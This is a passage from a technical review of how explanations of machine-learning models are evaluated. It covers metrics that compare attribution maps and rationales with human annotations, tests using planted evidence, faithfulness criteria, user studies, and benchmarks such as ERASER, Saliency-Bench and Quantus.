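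Even the simple version needs care with statistical tests, because thirty marks made by three people on one review are not independent observations. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should resample whole texts, and preferably annotators as well, rather than individual marks.

### What researchers have tried with explanations

Some studies have applied parts of this approach to explanations. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Muddamsetty and colleagues used KL divergence and area under the curve to compare two attribution methods with the gaze of medical experts viewing retinal images. Both methods' maps were close to the experts' gaze. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) calculates the KL divergence between gaze maps and models' heat maps after adding 0.0000000001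 to every pixel. As the review shows, the constant can greatly affect the result when a heat map has zeros where people looked.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) converts attribution scores into a distribution. It uses 18 pictures from an older experiment in which people heard sentences such as "the boy will eat the cake" while looking at a scene. People tended to look at the cake as soon as they heard "eat", but not when they heard "move", which could also apply to the toys in the picture.

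Shankar and colleagues calculated attribution scores for four versions of CLIP, set negative scores to zero, which worked better than the alternatives they tried, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They then measured how much more attribution fell on the target object than on the others. Before the sentence named the object, this preference was 0.23 to 0.32 higher with verbs like "eat" than with verbs like "move", a significant difference for all four models. The test only checks whether the models reproduce this difference between verbs. It doesn't score how well they predict individual fixations, although the distributions could have been used to calculate information gain.

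Christian and colleagues corrected for centre bias in another way. They correlated their captioning models' attention with people's gaze after statistically removing what both shared with the average gaze map from the other 199 photographs. All four models still agreed with people more than expected by chance, but their scores were lower than before the correction. Removing the average map serves the same purpose as the baseline in information gain, but the result is a correlation rather than a number of bits.

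*HumanVQA* (2026) compares attribution maps and gaze by how much of the picture each covers. In its examples, the maps of models that only match images with text are diffuse, while those of models that generate text concentrate on the regions relevant to the question. Coverage describes how focused a map is but not where it focuses, so two maps can have the same low coverage even if they highlight opposite corners of the picture.

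For text, *Disagreeing Rationales* uses KL divergence to train models' attention on graded rationales and Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare predicted labels with annotators' votes. It compares the models' rationales with human ones using overlap and the precision–recall curve. It also calculates the entropy of the attention weights, but only to measure how spread out they are. On the invented review, P has an entropy of 1.80 bits and Q has 2.43, so P is the more focused map even though it predicts the marks less well.

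None of these studies both scores attribution maps by information gain over a baseline and compares the result with a held-out human ceiling, although this procedure is well established for gaze. It could be extended to attribution without new annotations, because datasets such as HateXplain already have marks from several people for each text. But with only two or three annotators per text, the ceiling would be too uncertain to show whether a method had reached human level.

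In attribution papers, bits can also measure something other than agreement with people. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) uses no human marks; it adds noise inside a network and estimates how much information from each part of the image the network uses for its prediction. A map could correctly show that the husky classifier takes most of its information from the snow and still have a negative information gain as a prediction of what people would mark.

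### How informative a written rationale is

Written rationales have no position in the input to compare with an attribution map, but researchers can measure how much they help to predict the label. If X is the question, Y the label and R the rationale, the basic quantity is:

information from R = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

The first term is a model's remaining uncertainty about the label given only the question, and the second is its uncertainty given both the question and the rationale. The value depends on the type of model, because a weak model may be unable to use a rationale that would help a stronger one.

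A rationale that merely states "the answer is true" scores well on this measure because it removes nearly all the uncertainty, but it explains nothing. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to correct for this. They first train a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone and use Integrated Gradients to find the words that reveal the label. They then create versions of the rationale in which those words fit a different label. Finally, they train the evaluating model on all the versions and penalise it for relying on the words that changed.

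The table shows results for StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. The middle column shows the basic measure without the three steps.

| Rationale | Basic measure | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
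| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

The values appear to use natural logarithms, in which one bit is 0.693. If so, stating the answer removes nearly all the uncertainty about a true-or-false label under the basic measure. Under RORA, stating the answer adds almost nothing to the value for the human-written facts.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues also scored rationales from four language models. GPT-4's rationales scored 0.283, and those from Flan-T5 Large, the smallest model, scored 0.061. The scores ranked all four models in the same order as human ratings did, while an earlier measure, REV, put Flan-T5 Large first and GPT-4 third. GPT-4's rationales also scored more than twice as high as the human-written facts, probably because those facts list what a reader needs to know without explaining the reasoning.

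RORA therefore does not measure agreement with people, because a rationale can score well even if no annotator would have written it, as long as it helps a model reach the label. It also does not measure faithfulness, since the model that uses the rationale need not be the one that made the original prediction. Applying the same idea to highlighted words would be awkward because those words are already in the input. Only the choice of words could add information, and an annotator who knew the label may have revealed it through that choice. For example, in a dataset where people highlight personal attacks and leave harmless comments unmarked, the presence of a highlight reveals the label.

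## Whether agreement with people shows that an attribution is correct

Token F1, share of mass and information gain all measure how well an attribution map matches people's marks. Researchers often treat a good match as a sign that the map is also correct, meaning that it shows what the model used. They rarely spell out the argument for this, but it runs roughly as follows:

- People mark the real evidence for a label.
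- An accurate model uses the real evidence.
- A correct attribution map highlights what the model used.
- Therefore, a correct map matches people's marks.

If all of this held exactly, a map that matched the marks perfectly would also have to be correct. The statement about correct maps is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether people mark the real evidence and whether accurate models use it.

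People often mark only part of the evidence, and for some labels there is nothing for them to mark. An attribution map can therefore score lower because it is more complete than the annotation.

Accurate models can also use other evidence, as the husky classifier did. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that adds a small timestamp to its images. The centre sees many more cancer cases, so a model could predict cancer quite accurately from the timestamp. Testing the model on more images from the same two places would not reveal that it was using the timestamp.

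A more basic problem is that an annotation of a photograph stays the same whichever model is being explained. A map that highlights a husky gets the same score whether the classifier used the dog or the background. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to scoring explanations against any reference that doesn't change with the model.

A match between an attribution map and people's marks is evidence that the map is correct only if there is independent reason to think that the model uses what people mark. Even then, the strength of the evidence depends on how often incorrect maps also match. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included heat maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph and has no access to the classifier. Such maps would probably match rectangles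 around objects quite well. If correct maps matched people's marks in 80% of photographs and maps like these in 70%, a match would multiply the odds that a map is correct by only 1.14.

### Giving models only what people marked

One way to test whether models use what people mark is to delete everything else. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this with six text datasets and four kinds of model. They adapted DeYoung and colleagues' tests for model explanations and applied them to human rationales. If p is the model's probability for the label it predicted from the full text, then:

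sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(unmarked words only))

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. But a model that already favours one label when it sees no text at all has little confidence to lose. Carton and colleagues therefore measured how much confidence the text adds and rescaled both scores by it:

null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text))

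normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Suppose a model gives the invented review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.80 with only "acting" and "superb", to 0.30 with only the other six words, and to 0.60 with no text. Sufficiency is 0.85, compared with 0.65 for an empty rationale, so normalised sufficiency is (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.57. Comprehensiveness is 0.65, and dividing it by 0.35 gives 1.86, which the procedure caps at 1. The uncapped value exceeds 1 because the other six words include "drags", which lowers the probability of a positive review below the 0.60 given by no text.

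Human rationales often did badly on these tests. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, then a standard language model, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are simpler and less accurate models. This comparison used the scores before normalisation, so it may partly reflect differences in confidence, since confidence that starts at only 60% cannot fall far. Comprehensiveness, by contrast, was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the simpler models, which evidently could reach the same prediction from words that people had not marked.

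A low sufficiency score can have at least three causes, one of which is an incomplete rationale. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotation contained the release date but not the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005.

The model may also have failed to learn what people know. In another example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. Those two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the rationale's sufficiency was only 0.002.

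The third possibility is that deletion itself makes the model less accurate, because the model was trained on whole texts and is now tested on fragments. Carton and colleagues checked this by training new models on the marked words alone. In four of the six datasets, these models did better on marked words than models trained on full texts, and in three they also beat models trained and tested on full texts. Some of that gain may come from annotators revealing the label through their choice of which words to mark.

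Keeping only the words marked in a rationale can lower a model's confidence without lowering its accuracy. The rationales for MultiRC and for sentences from film reviews had almost the same sufficiency, about 0.85, but keeping only the marked words raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on the film reviews. Scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so two equally accurate versions of one model can produce different scores for the same rationale.

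These results are from 2020 and don't measure today's models. But the same three causes can lower the score of a human rationale on any model, and the test alone cannot distinguish between them.

### Where deletion tests go wrong

Researchers also use deletion to evaluate attribution maps. They remove the highest-scoring features first and expect the model's confidence to fall quickly. The test fails when either of two features is enough for the prediction, as when a review contains "great" twice. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test then counts whichever feature it removes first as useless.

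Retraining the model after each deletion avoids testing it on unfamiliar fragments but creates a different error. If the original model relied on the deleted feature and the retrained model reaches the same accuracy using another, the deleted feature wrongly appears unimportant to the original model.

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted part. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeat the criticism that such a test favours attribution methods that use the same replacement internally. For example, a test that paints regions grey favours a method that computes its scores by painting regions grey.

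### Planting the evidence

Zhou and colleagues instead altered a dataset so that they knew where the evidence was. They collected 1,200 photographs for each of several bird species and trained classifiers on pairs of species that are easy to confuse. For their main experiment, they prepared the photographs in two steps:

1. They kept each photograph's label with probability 0.5 and otherwise switched it to the other one, so the bird no longer gave any clue to the label.
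2. They altered part of every photograph whose new label was positive. They added a watermark, blurred the area, changed its brightness, shifted its hue or added noise.

A classifier that ignores the alteration can then do no better than chance. In general, if researchers keep each label with probability r, such a classifier's expected accuracy is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Any classifier that clearly exceeds this limit must be using the alteration.

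Zhou and colleagues then calculated how much of each map fell in the altered area:

attribution share = sum of absolute scores inside the area / sum of absolute scores everywhere

They used the same area in the unaltered photographs, because a classifier can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label. Earlier tests often did not account for this.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers, and 70% of them reached an accuracy of over 95%. For these, nearly all the attribution should have been inside the area, whatever its size. They tested five methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution in an area that covered 40% of the image. A map with the same score everywhere would have put 40% there.

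The methods also did worst where users would need them most. They generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP's share rose as the watermark became more visible, but people would notice an obvious watermark without help. No method consistently revealed the fainter alterations.

The target of nearly 100% may be slightly too strict for some alterations. A classifier might compare one part of a photograph with the rest to tell whether that part is unusually bright or blurred. The rest then helps with the prediction even though it can't be used alone to predict the label, so a correct map could give it some attribution. This is less of a problem for watermarks, which a classifier can recognise without a comparison.

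A second experiment used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. Zhou and colleagues changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model with attention weights reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%. Attention may have given the articles so little weight partly because this model mixes information from neighbouring words before it assigns the weights, so the word next to an article can carry the article's information.

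Models that select their own rationales did much better on the same reviews, and most picked almost exactly the articles. But when Zhou and colleagues made the articles in only one half of each review informative, these models sometimes also picked articles from the other half, even though the prediction did not depend on them.

The beer reviews are the clearest counterexample to the claim that agreement with people shows an attribution is correct. A person asked why a review is positive would mark words of praise. An attribution map that matched those marks perfectly would be completely wrong about this model, even though the model is 97% accurate.

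Randomising the labels makes this conclusion safe. An earlier dataset paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds, and its creators expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both together, so nobody could say in advance which of these a correct map should show.

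### Building the model as well as the data

Even a model that must use the planted evidence may not use all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but did not use the objects in the centre. A test that required both to be highlighted would have penalised a correct map. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' attribution share less, because that measure only requires attribution to stay inside the area, not to fill it.

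Zhang and colleagues solved this by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels by detecting each colour, counting its pixels and comparing the totals. Every pixel of the most common colour therefore counts equally in favour of the answer, and pixels of the other colours count against it.

This network revealed an error that comparing locations would have missed. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, correctly highlighted the coloured patches, but it gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to others nearby, even when their colours were similar.

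Zhang and colleagues also built a version that reacts unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle, as a trained network might react to images unlike its training data. They used it to show that deletion tests are unreliable, because deleting part of an image can itself create this kind of input.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to many small mechanisms, each with its own network and data. In one network, some features cancel others. In medicine, for example, a normal temperature could stop being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Another network's output depends on a feature being zero, like a heart rate of zero. Some methods may give such a feature a score of zero, even though it is crucial to the output. The tests also uncovered a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements attribution.

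A third option is to let a trained model supply the reference answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a framework that uses artificial birds made of separate parts, such as wings and a beak. The importance of a part is the amount by which the model's output changes when the part is removed:

importance of a part = output for the whole input − output without the part

Researchers can remove a wing from an artificial bird without leaving a grey hole. The reference also reflects whatever the model has learned, including spurious patterns. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the framework to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used attribution methods.

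The formula still has the same weakness as a deletion test. If either wing alone is enough for the model to recognise the bird, both wings get an importance of zero. The formula also favours the many attribution methods that define importance the same way.

All these tests are less realistic so that the correct attribution can be known. A hand-built colour counter has one simple mechanism, but a network trained on photographs may combine thousands of weak cues. Lee and colleagues accept that their data simplify real situations but argue that problems such as interacting features also occur in medicine and finance. Zhang and colleagues treat their test as a way to reject methods rather than approve them. A method that fails on a simple network is hard to trust on a complicated one, but passing shows only that the method works on the simple network.

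Zhou and colleagues recommend a compromise that stays closer to the real application. Before explaining the real model, developers would plant known features in their own data, train a model that has to use them, and check whether their chosen attribution method finds them. This test would still not show whether the method can find a pattern that nobody thought to plant.

### Scoring without a reference answer

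Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a method for evaluating explanations on tabular data without a reference answer. It is based on the idea that important features should help predict what the model will do. AXE takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match the prediction being explained. Because all the cases come from the dataset, it doesn't have to delete or distort anything.

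Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever the first of two features is positive and ignores the second. An explanation that ranks the first feature highest scores close to 1, because cases with similar values of that feature nearly all get the same answer. If the explanation ranks the second feature highest, it scores about 0.5, since cases with similar values of that feature are split between "yes" and "no".

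Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to hide discrimination. Each model based its decisions on a protected feature such as sex or race, but was built to make LIME or SHAP report a harmless decoy. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature above those that named a decoy. A test that changes the features an explanation ranks as important failed in three of the ten, and one that changes the features it ranks as unimportant failed in seven.

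This is a good result for AXE, but the models in these comparisons used a single feature, which makes the right answer unusually clear. Another limitation is that AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If every wolf in a dataset stands in snow, the animal and the snow predict the husky classifier's output equally well, and AXE could not show which one the classifier relies on. In some of the comparisons, explanations that named features the models ignored still averaged as much as 0.79.

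### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Tests of faithfulness can also disagree when none of them is faulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (how badly the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input). They prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

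Their example of a rejected loan application shows how this can happen. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The table gives three measures of each factor's importance.

| Factor | Fall in score if it alone is corrected | Rise in score if it alone is present | Shapley value |
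|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy use of credit | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Comprehensiveness corresponds to the fall in score, so it ranks an explanation that names heavy use of credit above one that names missed payments. Sufficiency corresponds to the rise, so it ranks them the other way round. Shapley values split the joint effect between the two factors that cause it.

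The choice matters because American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley value. In this example, a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries. If the record of credit use was wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either named factor, but the notice would not lead them to check it.

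Ranking factors by the fall in score would not always be better, because it would miss two bad factors if either one alone were enough to trigger a penalty.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model, and they think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Researchers who replace human annotations with a faithfulness score therefore still have to justify their choice of score. Not every map is defensible, though, since a factor that the model ignores would get zero in all three columns of the table.

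### What comparison with people can still show

When there are other reasons to trust an attribution method, comparing its maps with human marks tests whether the model uses the evidence people would want it to use. A low score is then a reason to inspect the model rather than discard the map. For example, LIME's maps showed that the husky classifier was using snow.

As a second defence, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue in *EXSUM* that maps which fit people's expectations are easier to understand, though they agree that a match does not show that a map is correct.

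People's expectations can mislead them about what an attribution map means. In one film review, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score close to zero. Across the dataset, only 3.1% of the words rated more positive than "memorable" scored at least as high, and over a third of filler words had scores that were not negligible. A reader who saw only that review might wrongly conclude that the model gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores filler words. A map that contradicts people's expectations can improve their understanding, for example by showing that a model relies on punctuation.

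### Whether high scores predict usefulness

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether maps that agree more closely with people also help people make better decisions. They showed 320 members of the public photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Some participants saw nothing else, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a method called Extremal Perturbation, a map of the most prominent object, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. The classifier had labelled some of the photographs correctly and others incorrectly, and the researchers had altered some to fool it.

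| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday photographs | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The attribution maps added little for everyday photographs, and Extremal Perturbation significantly reduced accuracy on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the maps often highlighted a dog's body without showing which feature identified the breed. In a smaller study of 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

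Nguyen and colleagues then took 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection and scored the attribution maps for these photographs against human-drawn boxes, using intersection over union, the pointing game, and a test of whether a box drawn around the highlighted area overlaps enough with the human one. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, these scores correlated with participants' accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22. In every other case, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

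The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Only about two people judged some combinations of photograph and map, so the accuracy for a single photograph was very noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Participants could also often recognise the object without the map. But the averages draw on more answers, and they also show little benefit from the maps.

Colin and colleagues instead tested whether maps help people learn how a model behaves. Their 1,150 participants studied examples of a model's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new images. The new images were shown without maps so that a map could not give away the answer. The three tasks used a biased classifier of wolves and huskies, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified.

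The table shows participants' accuracy divided by that of people who learned without maps. A score of 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Heat map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

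None of the methods helped on everyday photographs. Colin and colleagues also found that no faithfulness score predicted when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex an attribution map was or how hard it was to see which feature it pointed to predicted failures better. For example, a map may correctly highlight a dog's head without showing whether the model used the ears, the fur or the shape of the muzzle.

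Grad-CAM helped most with the wolf and husky classifier, raising average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. The classifier relied on the background, so the maps that helped people understand how it worked would have scored badly against outlines of the animals.

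## Attempts at a common benchmark

Most of the results so far come from studies that each used their own texts or images, annotators and scoring rules. Several groups have tried to standardize this work with shared data or software. They have made more progress on file formats and scoring formulas than on what annotators should mark.

### Seven text datasets in one format

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER because researchers were testing explanations of text models on different datasets with different metrics, which made progress hard to track. They modelled it on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that they credit with rapid progress in general language models. ERASER puts seven datasets into one format, with a label and a human rationale for each input, fixed training and test sets, and code for the metrics. It measures agreement with the human rationales by overlap and by the area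 under the precision–recall curve, and faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

The datasets share a format, but each kept the rules its original annotators had followed, and Chiang and Lee found that several datasets are poorly documented. Inputs average 16 tokens in e-SNLI and nearly 4,800 in Evidence Inference. BERT could not handle the longest documents, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older way of representing words for two of the datasets. Differences in results between datasets may therefore reflect the models as well as the texts.

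Collecting exhaustive annotations created two standards within the same dataset. In the validation data, the original rationales cover about 7% of a film review and 1.4% of a medical article, while the exhaustive ones cover 19% and 4.5%. The choice of annotations can also affect the faithfulness scores, because ERASER's simplest faithfulness test deletes as many words as people marked on average. With the exhaustive annotations, it would delete more than twice as many words from each film review, even with the same model and explanation. DeYoung and colleagues avoided this in their main results by averaging over five fixed shares of the text, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

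The table shows some of those results. Agreement is the area under the precision–recall curve, and higher is better for both measures.

| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Gradient | LIME | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
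| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

The two measures rank the methods in exactly opposite orders on the first three datasets, but in the same order on e-SNLI. Someone who tested only on e-SNLI might therefore conclude that agreement with people is a good guide to faithfulness, although the results on film reviews suggest the opposite. LIME may have an advantage on comprehensiveness because it calculates its scores by removing words, as the test does.

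DeYoung and colleagues did not regard their metrics as settled, so they called their leaderboard a "results board" to avoid favouring any one metric. For the same reason, they published the test rationales, though they planned to collect more annotations and keep them hidden for future tests.

### Benchmarks for images and time series

Ji, Xue and colleagues, in *GTX*, brought together five existing datasets in 2023. Three are recordings from industrial plants under staged attacks, one has photographs of products with and without defects, and one is SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They describe all five as having human annotations, but the annotations record three different things:

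- For the plants, attack logs show which equipment was the target and when.
- For the products, people outlined the defects.
- For SQuAD, crowd workers marked the answer to each question.

Only the outlines closely resemble the annotations used elsewhere in this field. An attack log records what the attackers did, which may be only part of the evidence of an attack. If someone tampers with a valve and a tank overflows, the tank's water level is also good evidence, but an attribution map that highlights it could lose points. In SQuAD, the marked words are the answer the model should output, and the evidence for that answer may lie in the surrounding words.

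GTX also looks larger than it is. Its documentation lists about 1.3 billion human labels, but 99.7% of these come from counting every pixel in 1,256 photographs of defective products, each 1,024 by 1,024. The defects cover about 4% of a photograph on average.

Ji and colleagues compared the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient was on average about 18 percentage points more accurate on the plant data, while Integrated Gradients was about 3 points more accurate on the photographs. The gap on the plant data depended heavily on the model. For one plant, the plain gradient had an accuracy of 0.97 and Integrated Gradients 0.51 with a logistic regression, but 0.94 and 0.98 with a neural network.

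Accuracy is a poor measure here. Only about 1% of that plant's features are marked during an attack, so a map that highlighted nothing would be about 99% accurate. The reported F1 scores are also a poor measure. On SQuAD, both methods missed practically every marked word but still got an F1 of 0.81, when the paper's formula would give a score close to zero. Ji and colleagues probably averaged the F1 for marked words with the much higher F1 for unmarked ones.

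GTX explains in a footnote that the benchmark concerns patterns in the data, not the patterns a model has learned, so it does not test faithfulness.

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight image datasets, including photographs and medical scans, with one set of metrics. The tasks include classifying scenes, finding lung nodules and spotting prohibited items in X-rays of luggage. The annotations again vary. People marked the evidence by hand for the scenes, up to four radiologists outlined each nodule, and the luggage X-rays have bounding boxes. For three datasets, which contain 41% of the images, Zhang and colleagues list the annotation type as "foreground extraction", meaning that outlines of the object stand in for human explanations.

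The table shows six methods on one dataset of photographs, which a classifier labels as showing a man or a woman. The insertion score starts from a blank image, adds the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and records how the output changes.

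| Method | Overlap | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

Integrated Gradients has the highest overlap by a small margin and the lowest score on the other two measures. RISE does well on all three, but the paper that introduced it also introduced the insertion test, and both the method and the test run the model on partial images.

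Publishing all the scores together lets readers check the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than the other methods on the lung and pancreas scans. But in their results, Grad-CAM has the lowest overlap of the six methods on both types of scan, with both classifiers they tested.

A further problem, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the healthy pancreas scans come from one collection and the scans with tumours from another. A classifier could learn to tell the collections apart without finding a tumour, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of the hospital timestamp.

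### Shared software

OpenXAI and Quantus standardise the calculations more than the data. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) supplied six attribution methods, eleven metrics, sixteen trained models and public leaderboards. The first release covers only tabular data, such as credit applications and medical records, and has no human annotations. For seven of the eight datasets, nobody knows the correct attribution, so the metrics test properties such as whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly.

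Agarwal and colleagues designed the eighth dataset, which is synthetic, to fix a flaw in earlier ones. When the features that determine the labels are correlated with others, an accurate model may use the others instead, and an attribution that correctly shows this loses points.

To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues generate several well-separated clusters of cases and make the features vary independently within each one. For each cluster, they randomly choose which features affect the label and how strongly, then calculate the labels from them. Since no feature can substitute for another within a cluster, they can prove that any accurate model must use the chosen ones. But columns in real tables are often correlated, and correlated features are one of the main reasons attributions mislead people, so a method could do well on this dataset and still fail on a real credit file.

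Quantus is a more general toolkit. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), it sorts its metrics into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. Human annotations matter mainly for localisation, which tests whether an attribution map falls inside a given region. Users must supply that region, and Quantus does not control how it was drawn.

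Research groups using the same code can still get different results unless they agree on the settings. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) observes that researchers with standard implementations still report conflicting findings because they choose different datasets, thresholds and replacements for deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement.

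### What people still use

Quantus shows the clearest signs of current use. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a new quality measure to it. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey recommended it as a reference implementation, and a month later *Does Explainability Transfer?* used Quantus for its experiments.

Sarpong and Commey call ERASER the standard evaluation for text classification. They also list it as an example of "application-grounded" evaluation, which they define as testing on deployed tasks with experts in the field. ERASER does not fit that definition well, because it consists largely of crowd workers' annotations of short texts.

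The evidence for the others is weaker. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) calls for reform of several benchmarks, including OpenXAI, which suggests that people still know about OpenXAI but not that anyone maintains it. The paper also describes two newer frameworks, LATEC and PASTA, as ready to build on. Ji and colleagues planned a new version of GTX for August 2023, possibly with graphs and legal contracts, but it is unclear whether they released it.

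### Whether the lack of a standard holds the field back

Many papers assert that the lack of a common benchmark has slowed progress in feature attribution. *Does Explainability Transfer?* states that inconsistent settings make it impossible to compare methods reliably across papers, and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* calls the variety of evaluations a significant barrier. Neither statement is evidence in itself. The claim has two parts, that results are hard to compare and that attribution methods would have improved faster with a standard.

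*Saliency-Bench* reports that Grad-CAM's overlap with radiologists' outlines of lung nodules on CT scans is 0.10 for one classifier and 0.08 for the other. A 2026 study of lung cancer detection, which used the same kind of data, reported an overlap of 0.72. The classifiers, the size of the lesions, the cropping of the scans or the threshold could each account for part of the difference, so these scores don't establish how accurate Grad-CAM is on lung scans in general.

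A review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a dataset's ground truth. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, publishes an online list that divides these into 69 that use human annotations and 50 that use synthetic data. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score.

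These counts exaggerate the variety in everyday practice, because Dembinsky and colleagues included only publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one. Papers that used ERASER's metrics unchanged would not have appeared, however many there were. Even so, 69 publications each introduced a new way to use human annotations.

Rankings also reversed when Karagoz and colleagues switched between soft and hard scoring and when Chiang and Lee added example annotations. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a study in which methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which the method ranked highest on one faithfulness metric was often the lowest on another.

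But the reversals in ERASER and *Saliency-Bench* happened even though each benchmark used the same data and code for every method. A common benchmark makes such conflicts easier to see but doesn't resolve them, because the metrics measure different things.

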